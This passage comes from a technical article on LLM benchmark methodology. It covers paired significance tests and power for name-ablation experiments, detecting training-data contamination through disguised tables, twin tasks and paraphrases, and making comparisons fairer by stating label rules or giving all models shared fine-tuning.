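Pairing the results by question makes a big difference here. If the tester treated 70.0 and 72.4 percent as scores on two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the p-value would be about 0.24. That calculation allows for one set being easier, which can't happen when both conditions use the same questions.

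The same 2.4-point gain would be much weaker evidence if 162 items had become right and 138 wrong. The statistic would then be 1.9 and the p-value about 0.17. A report should therefore give both counts. The largest drop that Alzahrani and colleagues found after deleting the subject, 0.60 points, is a net loss of about 84 questions. Their tables don't show how many answers changed in each direction, so a reader can't run the test.

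Five arms allow many comparisons, and each one adds another chance of a false positive. *The Shared Word* (2026), which compares models on Dutch word puzzles, uses the Holm correction to account for this. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Any corrected value that comes out lower than the one before it is raised to match. With four comparisons, a smallest p-value of 0.014 becomes about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A tester can avoid this increase for one main comparison by naming it in advance and correcting only the others.

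### How small an effect the test can detect

Before starting, the tester should work out whether the benchmark has enough items. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

2.8 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of items and d is the share whose result changes between the arms, in either direction. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the power.

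| Number of items | Detectable difference if 10% of items change | Detectable difference if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 14,042 | 0.7 points | 1.1 points |

The first row matches the size of GPQA, a widely used set of difficult science questions, and the last matches the size of MMLU. An ablation on GPQA could therefore find no significant difference even if the name changed the score by several points. In the earlier example of a model that already recognised 95 percent of the items, the name added only 0.6 points. Detecting a gain that small would take nearly 22,000 items if 10 percent of results changed.

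On very small benchmarks, the test may be unable to detect a difference. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so if 10 percent of the results change, only three problems are affected. Even if all three go from wrong to right, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.25. Six is the fewest changes that can bring the p-value below 0.05, and all six must be in the same direction.

These figures assume that the items are independent, and many are not. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) found clusters of questions with similar meanings in all 15 benchmarks and benchmark subsets they examined, including GSM8K. In tests of how well models resist attacks, the usual methods overstated the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the changes in the invented example clustered as strongly, the statistic of 6.0 would fall to between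 4.6 and 1.1, and the p-value would rise to between 0.03 and 0.30.

In a sign-flip test, the tester calculates the difference between the two arms for each item, then reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed average. *The Shared Word* applies this test to single items, but the tester can account for clusters by reversing the signs of all the differences in a cluster together.

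### Noise between runs

Many models give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used language models to flag programming tasks whose tests demand more than the description states. Running an identical prompt again changed 6 of the 138 flags, and adding the reference fix to the prompt changed 5. Without the repeat run, readers might have attributed all 5 changes to the reference fix.

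The tester should therefore run one arm twice. In the invented example, if two identical runs also differ on about 90 items, most of the 96 changes are probably noise. McNemar's test remains valid because noise is equally likely to help either arm, but the noise makes a real effect harder to detect.

Averaging several runs of each item reduces the noise. Researchers at Wharton tested different prompt wordings by running each question 25 times with each wording. On the 198 GPQA questions they used, that made 4,950 runs per model for each wording. That many runs can show precisely how a change affects those questions, but its effect on other questions of the same kind is still uncertain, however many times each one is run. With repeated runs, each item has an average score instead of a single right or wrong result, so the sign-flip test replaces McNemar's.

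The tester should also mix runs from all the arms instead of finishing one arm before starting the next. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the update will then affect all arms about equally.

### One template is not enough

A name may help in one prompt template and make no difference in another. Models can be sensitive to seemingly trivial details. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports results for 30 prompts that differed only in one separator character. On CommonsenseQA, one model scored 65.0 percent when the character was a question mark and between 79.0 and 81.4 percent with any of the other 29.

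Rewording a prompt can also change how models rank. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of originality in writing, tested five rewordings of its prompt. The median correlation between the model rankings from each pair of wordings was 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order.

A tester should therefore repeat all the arms in perhaps five templates, changing both the position of the name and the wording around it. The name effect is the difference between arms within each template. Gains of 2 to 3 points in all five are much better evidence than an average of 2.4 that comes from a gain of 12 in one template and nothing in the rest. In the second case, the name has probably interacted with some detail of that template, such as its instructions for answering.

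### How the grader reads the answer

Part of a name's effect may depend on how the grader finds the answer in a reply. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on a task that required the answer "True" or "False". Nearly all the replies broke the required format when the prompt had neither examples nor an instruction to reply with only one of those words, but almost none did when the instruction was included. A benchmark's name could have a similar effect if it cues the model to use the format.

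A lenient grader can hide such an effect. The GSM8K grader described in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) removes commas and currency symbols before it compares numbers, so "1,200" and "1200" get the same credit. An ablation with this grader could not detect that the name had led the model to drop the comma.

The tester can save the replies and grade them twice, once strictly and once by a lenient rule that accepts any clear statement of the right answer. Suppose strict grading gives the earlier result, with 60 items becoming right and 36 becoming wrong, and lenient grading gives 38 and 34. The gain falls from 2.4 points to 0.4, so about 2 points came from the form of the answers. The tester can also count the replies that the grader could not read with and without the name, because a drop when the name is added is often the first sign of a format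 effect.

### Names left elsewhere in the prompt

Deleting the name from the instructions isn't enough if it remains elsewhere in the model's input. It may be in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation) or in worked examples copied from the benchmark. For an agent, it may also be in a file path such as `/data/gsm8k/test/0412`, a tool name or an error message. Item numbers can identify the benchmark too. If a cue like this is in both versions, the comparison will underestimate the effect of the name.

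In the no-name arm, an agent that searches the web can still find the benchmark's name partway through a task. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searches that return web addresses containing a benchmark's name or question identifiers. The agent can read these addresses in the search results before it opens any page.

To check whether the model saw the benchmark's name, the tester should record everything the model receives, including tool results, and search the record for the name, common abbreviations and item numbers. If an agent found the name, it is better to block the pages that reveal the benchmark in every arm and run the items again than to discard those runs, because they may be on harder items, for which the agent searched longer.

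## Disguising the questions and writing new ones

Deleting a benchmark's name still leaves cues inside the questions, such as their wording, their numbers and the column headings of a table. A tester can weaken these cues by disguising the questions, or replace the questions with new ones. The most detailed evidence on disguise comes from data tables, because a tester can greatly change a table's appearance while keeping the patterns in its figures.

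### Four versions of the same table

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables. Six had been freely available online since before 2021, including Iris (measurements of flowers), Wine (chemical analyses) and Titanic (the ship's passengers). The other five had not been freely available before 2022. The researchers first ran four tests of memory:

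- The header test shows the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test hides one nearly unique value in a row, such as a passenger's name, and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the first piece of the next row, which allows a comparison with always guessing the most common one.

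Both models passed the header test on all six older tables. GPT-4 also completed 222 of 250 rows from Titanic and 125 of 136 from Iris, but none of 250 from Adult, the table of census records. It completed almost no rows of the new tables.

The researchers then gave the models an ordinary prediction task. Each prompt contained 20 complete rows and one row without its label, such as whether a passenger survived, which the model had to predict. They presented every table in four formats:

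| Format | Changes to the data | Does the prompt name the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Yes |
| Perturbed | Digits altered so that values move by about 1 percent; names and ID numbers replaced | Yes |
| Task | As perturbed, with columns and categories reworded and figures rounded | No |
| Statistical | As task, with all words turned into numbers, every column rescaled and the headings replaced by X1, X2 and so on | No |

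The next table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on the five older tables in this experiment and on four of the new ones.

| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| ACS Income (new) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| FICO (new) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
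| ICU (new) | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| ACS Travel (new) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

Bordt and colleagues report an average fall of 6 points on the memorised tables, which matches the drop in GPT-4's average from 89.2 in the original format to 82.8 in the task format. The same changes did not lower GPT-4's scores on the new tables. They can also change how methods compare. GPT-4's lead over logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, shrank from 17 points on the original Titanic table to 1 point in the task format.

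Titanic accounts for much of the effect. Between the original and perturbed formats, GPT-4 lost 14 points on Titanic and an average of 1.5 on the other four memorised tables. This is probably because perturbing Titanic replaced the passengers' names, and GPT-4 had supplied the right name for 236 of 250 passengers in the feature completion test. It may have known who survived without the table, since a named passenger's fate is a historical fact. GPT-3.5 had memorised Titanic almost as well, with 238 names and 194 rows, but it scored only 81 percent on the original and lost 3 points. A model can therefore memorise a table but make little use of it in its predictions.

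### What these formats say about the name

The prompt for both the original and perturbed versions of Iris mentioned "the famous Iris flower data set". Because the name stayed the same across these formats, losing it can't explain GPT-4's 14-point fall on Titanic. The fall shows that recognising individual rows helped the model, and that the dataset's name did not make up for the loss of the passengers' names.

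Moving from the perturbed to the task format removes the dataset's name, but it also changes the column headings, the categories and the rounding. GPT-4 lost 8 points on Wine at this step, and any of these changes could be responsible. Chance may also have contributed, since 8 points is only about 14 of Wine's 178 rows. The score then rose by 3 points in the statistical format, which removes more cues.

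Running the original rows with a generic prompt, and the reworded rows with the dataset's name, would separate the effect of the name from that of the other changes. Bordt and colleagues reported neither run. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, which showed less sign of having memorised whole tables. Both models scored about 3 points lower on average in the task format than in the original.

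### Guessing the missing values

Silvestri and colleagues used a multiple-choice test that found contamination in four of eight public tables. They also made four versions of each table. The "real" version is unchanged. The "like" version draws every value at random from its own column, so common values stay common but the rows are no longer genuine. The "swapped" version exchanges the values within each column, turning one category into another and high numbers into low ones. The "obfuscated" version replaces the headings and categories with codes.

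Their prompts name the dataset in the real, like and swapped versions. The obfuscated version removes the name as well as the meaning of the columns, and its prompt refers only to "a tabular dataset".

The table shows the percentage of times Llama 70B picked the right missing values from five options. Random guessing would give 20%. The test found contamination in Adult, Credit, Iris and Titanic. Diabetes is one of the four datasets where it found none, and the last row is an artificial dataset that no model could have seen.

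| Table | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 72 | 57 | 23 | 19 |
| Credit | 39 | 23 | 32 | 68 |
| Iris | 53 | 25 | 12 | 17 |
| Titanic | 57 | 54 | 12 | 28 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 18 | 14 | 42 |
| Artificial | 18 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

The like version shows how well a model can score by using how common each value is. On Titanic, that seems to explain nearly all of Llama 70B's success, since it did almost as well on rows that never existed. To allow for this, Silvestri and colleagues compared the models with two simple programs that use the frequency of each value. One always picks the most likely option, and the other picks at random but favours more likely options. On Iris, where Llama 70B beat at least one of these programs, its accuracy fell from 53 to 25 percent in the like version. But that version also breaks the natural relationship between a flower's measurements,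 which a model could have learned without seeing the table.

Obfuscation cut Llama 70B's accuracy sharply on Adult, Iris and Titanic but raised it by 29 points on Credit. Three of the other five models also improved on Credit, while Qwen 32B fell from 81 to 53 percent. On Diabetes, Llama 70B did much better with the codes than with the real headings. Models may improve on Credit because each row contains several monthly bills for the same customer, so a model can look for the option that resembles the other bills. The real headings may lead it to reason about customers instead. If so, a model can succeed on Credit without remembering the table, and the evidence of contamination there is weak.

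These results concern guessing hidden values. Silvestri and colleagues did not measure how much contamination raises a model's score on the predictions people normally use the tables for.

### When a disguise changes the difficulty

The main objection to disguised items, which also applies to coded column headings, is that the disguise may make a question harder or remove useful information. A lower score may therefore have nothing to do with memory.

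Bordt and colleagues checked that logistic regression scored about the same on all four formats, so the patterns in the figures had survived. That is a useful check on the data, but it can't settle the objection, because logistic regression never used the meaning of the headings in the first place. A better reply is to make the same change to data the model has not seen and subtract the cost:

estimated inflation = (original − disguised, on old items) − (original − disguised, on unseen items)

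In the task format, GPT-4's average on the four new tables above did not fall, so the disguise itself does not seem to have lowered scores, and the 6-point fall on the memorised tables still needs explaining. In the statistical format, GPT-4 lost 14.8 points on the memorised tables but also lost 14.3 on the new ones, so the formula gives an estimate of half a point for the effect of memory.

The two formats give such different estimates for the same model and tables because the formula assumes that a disguise lowers scores on old and new items equally. That assumption is doubtful in the statistical format. Wine and Iris are easy to classify from the numbers alone, and scores on them fell little, whereas classifying the new tables seems to depend more on what the columns mean. Testers should therefore prefer a mild disguise that barely lowers scores on unseen data, so that the estimate depends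 little on the assumption.

Another way to measure how much rewording itself lowers scores is to give the same questions to a model that has not seen them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, did this with original and paraphrased questions from four text benchmarks. On HellaSwag, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because the rewording made the possible endings harder to tell apart. Without a correction for this drop, every model would have looked contaminated.

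To test whether the corrected gap detects real contamination, they used results from 74 Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on known material. Training on the test questions produced an average corrected gap of 18.7 points, and a single pass through them produced 6.2. Training on the benchmark's official training questions had no effect, with a gap of −1.2.

Xiao and Cheng regard that last result as evidence that the method avoids false alarms. It also reveals a limit for studying identity cues, because comparing originals with paraphrases detects item recall but can completely miss learned label conventions. A model that has practised on the training questions may have learned the benchmark's conventions, and it can apply them to both versions because a paraphrase keeps them. Only two models had this kind of training, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the number.

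They also ranked 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, by their scores on each version of the questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. That is reassuring for comparisons among those models, but contamination they all share could still have raised every score.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester disguises 500 old items and 500 fresh ones in the same way.

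| Items | Original wording | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 old items | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| 500 fresh items | 71% | 67% | 4 points |

The disguise lowers the score by 4 points on items the model can't have seen, so the remaining 6 points of the drop on old items may come from recognising them. If the disguise changed the result on 90 old items and 70 fresh ones, counting changes in both directions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points. That gives a range of about 1 to 11 points, which is too wide to use for correcting the score.

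After the disguise, the model still scores 7 points higher on the old items than on the fresh ones. The old items may be easier, or the model may still recognise some of them. To find out, the tester can repeat the earlier identification test on the disguised items and see whether the model still assigns them to the right benchmark. Renaming columns, for example, may be a poor disguise. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, point out that the same records can circulate under slightly different column names, so a model may have trained on a renamed copy too.

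Disguised items can also make a name ablation more sensitive. In the earlier example, the model identified the benchmark on 95 percent of items unaided, so adding the name raised the score by only 0.6 points. If a disguise cut identification to 30 percent and adding the name raised it to 90, the name would add 8.4 points. The tester would run original and disguised items, each with and without the name. If the name helps only on disguised items, this suggests that the model already recognised the benchmark from the original wording. The disguised items must still follow the benchmark's label conventions, or the name will not help the model answer them.

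### Questions from after the cutoff

Writing new questions avoids recall without altering any old ones. An early version of this approach compared whole datasets by their release dates. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and the first LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. They checked whether each model beat a program that always gives the most common label. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. On datasets that could not have been contaminated, the models rarely beat the program by a significant margin.

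Li and Flanigan checked whether newer datasets were simply harder. They left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and measured how well smaller models did after training on each remaining dataset. Those scores had no relationship with release year, which makes difficulty a less likely explanation. However, the older and newer datasets tested different things, and some models were tested on only three newer datasets. The conclusion about new tasks also applies only to models of that time, since current models solve many newly written problems.

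A release date does not prove that a dataset is fresh, either. Researchers tested GPT-3 models on the questions in FOMC, a dataset of statements about monetary policy, before publishing it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those requests in training. Testers who send fresh items to a commercial model should assume that its successor may have trained on them.

Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same forecasting task on data from before and after its training cutoff. The prompts listed the value of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's. For the Nasdaq index, the average error rose from 0.07 percent in 2020, before the cutoff, to 1.30 percent in 2022. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20 percent in 2022, so GPT-4's apparent skill at forecasting had disappeared. The prompts also named the series and the year, which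 may have helped the model recall the figures, but nobody ran the 2020 test without those details.

New questions written to an existing benchmark's rules match it more closely than a different dataset would, but they can still contain patterns that help models guess the answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a check in which models try to reproduce a hidden answer option. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, probably because of regularities in how the generator wrote them.

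Practice with a question format can also help a model on new questions in that format, so writing new questions would not remove this advantage. Gorla and Puduppully tested Tabula-8B, a language model trained on millions of tables, on questions about which quarter of the range a number falls into. They took another version of the same base model, which had been trained on general instructions, and trained it on 10,000 examples of this question format from other tables. This closed 71.3 percent of its gap with Tabula-8B.

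### Twin tasks for current models

A twin is a copy of an existing item with a detail changed so that the right answer is different. If the original asks for the number of bolts in 40 boxes of 30, the twin might ask about 40 boxes of 35. A model that relies on memory may answer 1200 instead of 1400.

MaxxBench, created by Lo and Lo, applies this idea to programming. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, then updates the solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a repeat of the comparison between original and changed tasks, using two current models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks and 62.5 percent of the changed versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

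According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which limits contamination. If the score drops on MaxxBench come from familiarity with DeepSWE, then DeepSWE has already lost part of the advantage of having new tasks.

But the comparison doesn't control for difficulty. An extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, and altered starting code may be harder to work with, so some of the 13- and 16-point falls could come from the changes themselves. Twins made in the same way from tasks the models could not have seen would provide the control.

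The errors a model makes on twins can be more informative than how far its score falls. If the model finds a twin harder, it should make many kinds of mistake, but if it recalls the original, it should tend to give the original's answer. Schaeffer and Räuker found such errors on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Kimi K3.1 stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests and kept applying one after they had edited the task to contradict it, which difficulty doesn't explain.

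To use this evidence, a tester should record the original answer beside each twin and count how often the model gives that answer to the twin. On arithmetic items, the tester should also check that the old answer isn't a natural mistake on the new question, using models that can't have seen the original as a baseline.

### Paraphrases in the training data

A disguise will fail if the model has already trained on similar rewordings. Developers usually look for benchmark items in their training data by searching for shared runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges that its search would miss paraphrased or translated items. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that reworded material from GPQA had entered its model's training. The score had risen slowly, with no sudden jump to prompt an investigation.

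In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that match a benchmark item in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem they checked in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76 percent of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Many MBPP exercises are common tasks, such as writing a function that flattens a nested list, so a match may be somebody's independent solution.

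They then trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark's items, either copied exactly or reworded, and tested it on both halves. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on the half used for training, then on the other half. Ranges cover different ways of rewording the items.

| Benchmark | Before training | After exact copies | After reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66 | 88 / 87 | 86–88 / 86–88 |
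| MBPP (programming) | 46 | 63 / 49 | 55 / 54 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37 | 48 / 43 | 28–39 / 28–37 |

Training on reworded MuSR items raised the score as much as training on exact copies, and the gain was as large on questions the model had not trained on. Accuracy on True Detective, another benchmark of the same kind, stayed at about 28 to 30 percent. On MBPP, the gain on unseen items was small enough to be chance. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded items had little effect or lowered the score.

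Part of the gain on MuSR could come from the training answers, which contained worked reasoning by a stronger model. A second experiment compared models trained on 10,000 ordinary examples with models trained on the same number, 5 percent of which were replaced by reworded MuSR items. On MuSR questions outside the training set, the reworded items added 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Spiesberger and colleagues call the 5 percent share realistic, but they calculated it from how often MBPP-like exercises occur in Olmo 3's data. They found no reworded MuSR items in that data, so the result shows what effect such a share can have, but is weaker evidence of how often it occurs for a benchmark as unusual as MuSR.

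A paraphrase can be as familiar to a model as the original question. Xiao and Cheng tested this with models trained on paraphrased benchmark questions. Comparing the originals with the paraphrases gave a corrected gap of −9.1 points and flagged none of the models. The gap was 33.4 points when they compared the paraphrases with newly written questions.

Fresh questions solve that problem, but they can still inflate a score if they follow the original benchmark's rules. The extra points on unseen MuSR questions would also appear on fresh questions written to MuSR's rules, although they did not carry over to True Detective. Those points are a real gain if the score is meant to measure skill at MuSR-style problems, but mostly inflation if it is meant to measure reasoning in general. A tester who wants to make the broader claim therefore needs a third set of questions, from a different benchmark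 of the same ability, with its own format and conventions.

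## Stating the answer rules openly

A model can infer some rules from a benchmark's name that a tester could instead state in the prompt. For example, the name "MultiNERD" may lead a model to leave pronouns unlabelled, but a plain instruction could do the same. To measure how much of a name's effect comes from such rules, the tester writes the label conventions into the prompt, leaves out the name, and gives every model the same text. If adding the name then makes no difference, its earlier gain probably came from rules that the tester could have given every model.

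### Measuring the name's effect with the rules in place

The tester needs four arms to measure the name's effect both with and without the rules. In this invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 items in each arm.

| | Invented name | True name | Gain from the true name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules left out | 70.0% | 76.0% | 6.0 points |
| Rules written in | 77.0% | 77.5% | 0.5 points |

Stating the answer rules cuts the gain from naming the benchmark by 5.5 points, from 6 to 0.5. If about 10 percent of the results change in each comparison of names, the 95 percent margin of error on that reduction is about 2.8 points. The rules therefore account for at least 2.7 of the original 6 points and may account for all of them. The remaining half point has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the name could still add a point or two for some other reason.

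Suppose instead that the name raised the score from 77 to 83 percent with the rules in place. The cause could be item recall, longer working, or a convention the tester forgot to write down. If neither the rules nor the name changes the score, the model may have recognised the benchmark from its questions and followed the conventions all along.

The tester can find the rules in the annotation guidelines and the grader's code. It is better to reword the guidelines than to copy them, because they may be in the model's training data and their wording could act as an identity cue. The examples should be new as well. Even reworded rules may be unusual enough to identify the benchmark, so the tester should repeat the identification test with the rules in the prompt.

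### How far written rules can move a score

Most of the evidence comes from entity recognition, where the same label often covers different things in different datasets. In *GoLLIE*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Code Llama 7B to follow annotation guidelines. The prompt gave a definition and some example answers for each label. On datasets that neither model had trained on, GoLLIE averaged 55.3 F1, compared with 42.3 for a baseline built on the same model but given no guidelines.

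The 13-point gap does not come from the definitions alone. Sainz and colleagues also added several kinds of noise during training, to stop the model from recognising particular datasets and answering by habit. They then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full GoLLIE | 55.3 |
| Without shuffling the order of the labels | 55.9 |
| Without paraphrasing the guidelines | 54.8 |
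| Without hiding some label names | 54.6 |
| Without randomly dropping labels | 54.0 |
| Without example answers | 49.9 |
| Without any of these or the definitions | 42.3 |

Only the example answers and the dropped labels made a statistically significant difference. Removing the examples lowered the score by 5.4 points. Nobody tested a version that lacked only the definitions, so the table can't show how much the definitions alone contributed.

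The examples also gave the model information beyond the rules. When a dataset's guidelines had no examples, the researchers often used frequent answers from its training split. When the guidelines were not public, experts wrote new ones from labelled development data. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the model typical answers, so a tester writing rules for a name ablation should leave such answers out.

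On datasets that both models had trained on, the guidelines did not raise the average score. GoLLIE averaged 73.0 and the baseline 73.3. The baseline had already learned the conventions from thousands of labelled examples. A tester who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that the conventions don't matter.

Two later studies also found gains from written rules. In *Show Less, Instruct More* (Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues, 2024), definitions and guidelines raised a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's average F1 from 51.3 to 54.0. ChatGPT wrote these from a few examples, so they may have missed the benchmark makers' less obvious rules. In *SciER* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B did worse on every task when its prompts left out the definitions and annotation notes, even though each prompt still contained 30 similar worked examples.

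Newer models can gain a great deal from guidelines without any special training. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) tested three such models on medical abstracts, first with a short task description and the list of labels, then with the original human guidelines. The table shows F1 without and with the guidelines.

| Model | NCBI Disease | BC5CDR | BioRED |
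|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 → 73 | 80 → 85 | 74 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 → 63 | 68 → 76 | 61 → 67 |
| DeepSeek | 31 → 55 | 58 → 64 | 45 → 53 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores without guidelines mainly to mismatched labelling conventions, not to missing medical knowledge. The differences between datasets support this explanation. BC5CDR has only two labels, "chemical" and "disease", which are largely self-explanatory. NCBI Disease sorts disease mentions into four types, including "Modifier" and "CompositeMention", so a model could find every disease in an abstract and still lose most of the marks by choosing the wrong types.

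The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the rules, because the guidelines were close to their published form and could have helped a model recognise the dataset. The researchers also did not test whether giving the dataset's name would have produced the same gain, though that test would be easy to run on these three datasets.

How much a model gains also depends on how well it applies long instructions. With the guidelines, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 55 on NCBI Disease, while its ordinary chat model scored 29. Ranking models that all have the rules therefore partly measures how well they follow rules. That may be a realistic test for people who extract information from documents. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026), for example, puts each dataset's guidelines in the system prompt.

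### Conventions missing from the guidelines

A benchmark's gold labels don't always follow its written rules. MultiNERD's guidelines count years as times, but its gold labels leave years out. GoLLIE labelled the years, as the guidelines require, and scored 3.5 F1 on the time label. A model that had learned how the dataset is labelled in practice would score higher by breaking the written rule. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt could therefore raise that model's score, even if the prompt already included the full guidelines and the model recalled no test items.

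Other conventions are missing. Kim and colleagues had each model compare its answers with the gold labels on ten documents and add a rule for its most common kind of error. One new rule for GPT-5 was to label conditions that appear in a list, such as "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The added rules raised scores on 100 other NCBI Disease abstracts by 1 to 3 points. A tester can do the same with a benchmark's training items before concluding that the benchmark's name supplies something other than rules.

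A model may also fail to follow a rule stated in the prompt. GoLLIE often labelled political parties as organisations, even when the prompt defined a separate label for them, because its training datasets had treated them that way. If naming the benchmark still raises the score when the prompt states the rules, the tester should check which items changed. Gains concentrated on items that depend on those rules suggest that the model applies them more reliably when the prompt includes the name.

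### Giving every model the same training

Some developers train their models on many questions in a benchmark's style, and a paragraph of instructions may not make up for other models' lack of that practice. Another way to make a comparison fair is to give every model the same practice before testing it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models, which had not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers were starting to report more use of benchmark-like material in pretraining. To allow for differences in size and amount of training, they fitted the formula

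A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the score expected from guessing. Scores start to rise above r when log C passes c, and α sets how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to 0.5 points, and neither was statistically significant.

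They also checked that the method could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the same material, which gave the copies a lead over the originals of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training for both groups cut each lead to 0.6 points.

One objection is that an older model could learn mathematics, as well as the form of the test, from 600,000 mathematics problems. The GSM8K result alone can't separate these two effects. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the format of the questions. It used HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the usual format, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. In the MMLU format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter.

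| Newer models' lead, in points | Usual format | MMLU format | MMLU format after shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear lead only when they had to choose a letter, so memory of the questions is unlikely to explain the lead. They seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests in general, which does not require recognising a particular benchmark. The experiment also did not vary any benchmark's name.

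Shared training can also make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked about 76 percent of pairs in the same order before the training and 88 percent after it, on average.

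However, the choice of training data can matter a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked reasoning. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no training set. They first train the model on a single question with a known answer. The model then attempts each of the benchmark's own questions many times and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. This second stage doesn't use the gold answers. To check that the method didn't just fit the model to those questions, they trained models on half of the mathematics set and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost as well.

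Before this practice, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards, the gap nearly disappeared. The earlier scores came from other researchers' papers, so differences in test procedure may account for part of the change. However, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept a consistent advantage, which suggests that their training had improved more than their familiarity with the task.

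Shared training has two drawbacks for someone studying a name's effect. It doesn't erase a model's memory of particular items, so a contaminated model may keep its advantage. It also changes the model, so the score no longer applies to the version people use. Some commercial providers don't allow customers to fine-tune their models. Where fine-tuning is possible, the tester can repeat the name ablation afterwards. If the name helped only by supplying conventions or a familiar format, it should then add much less to the score.

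### Stating the opposite rule

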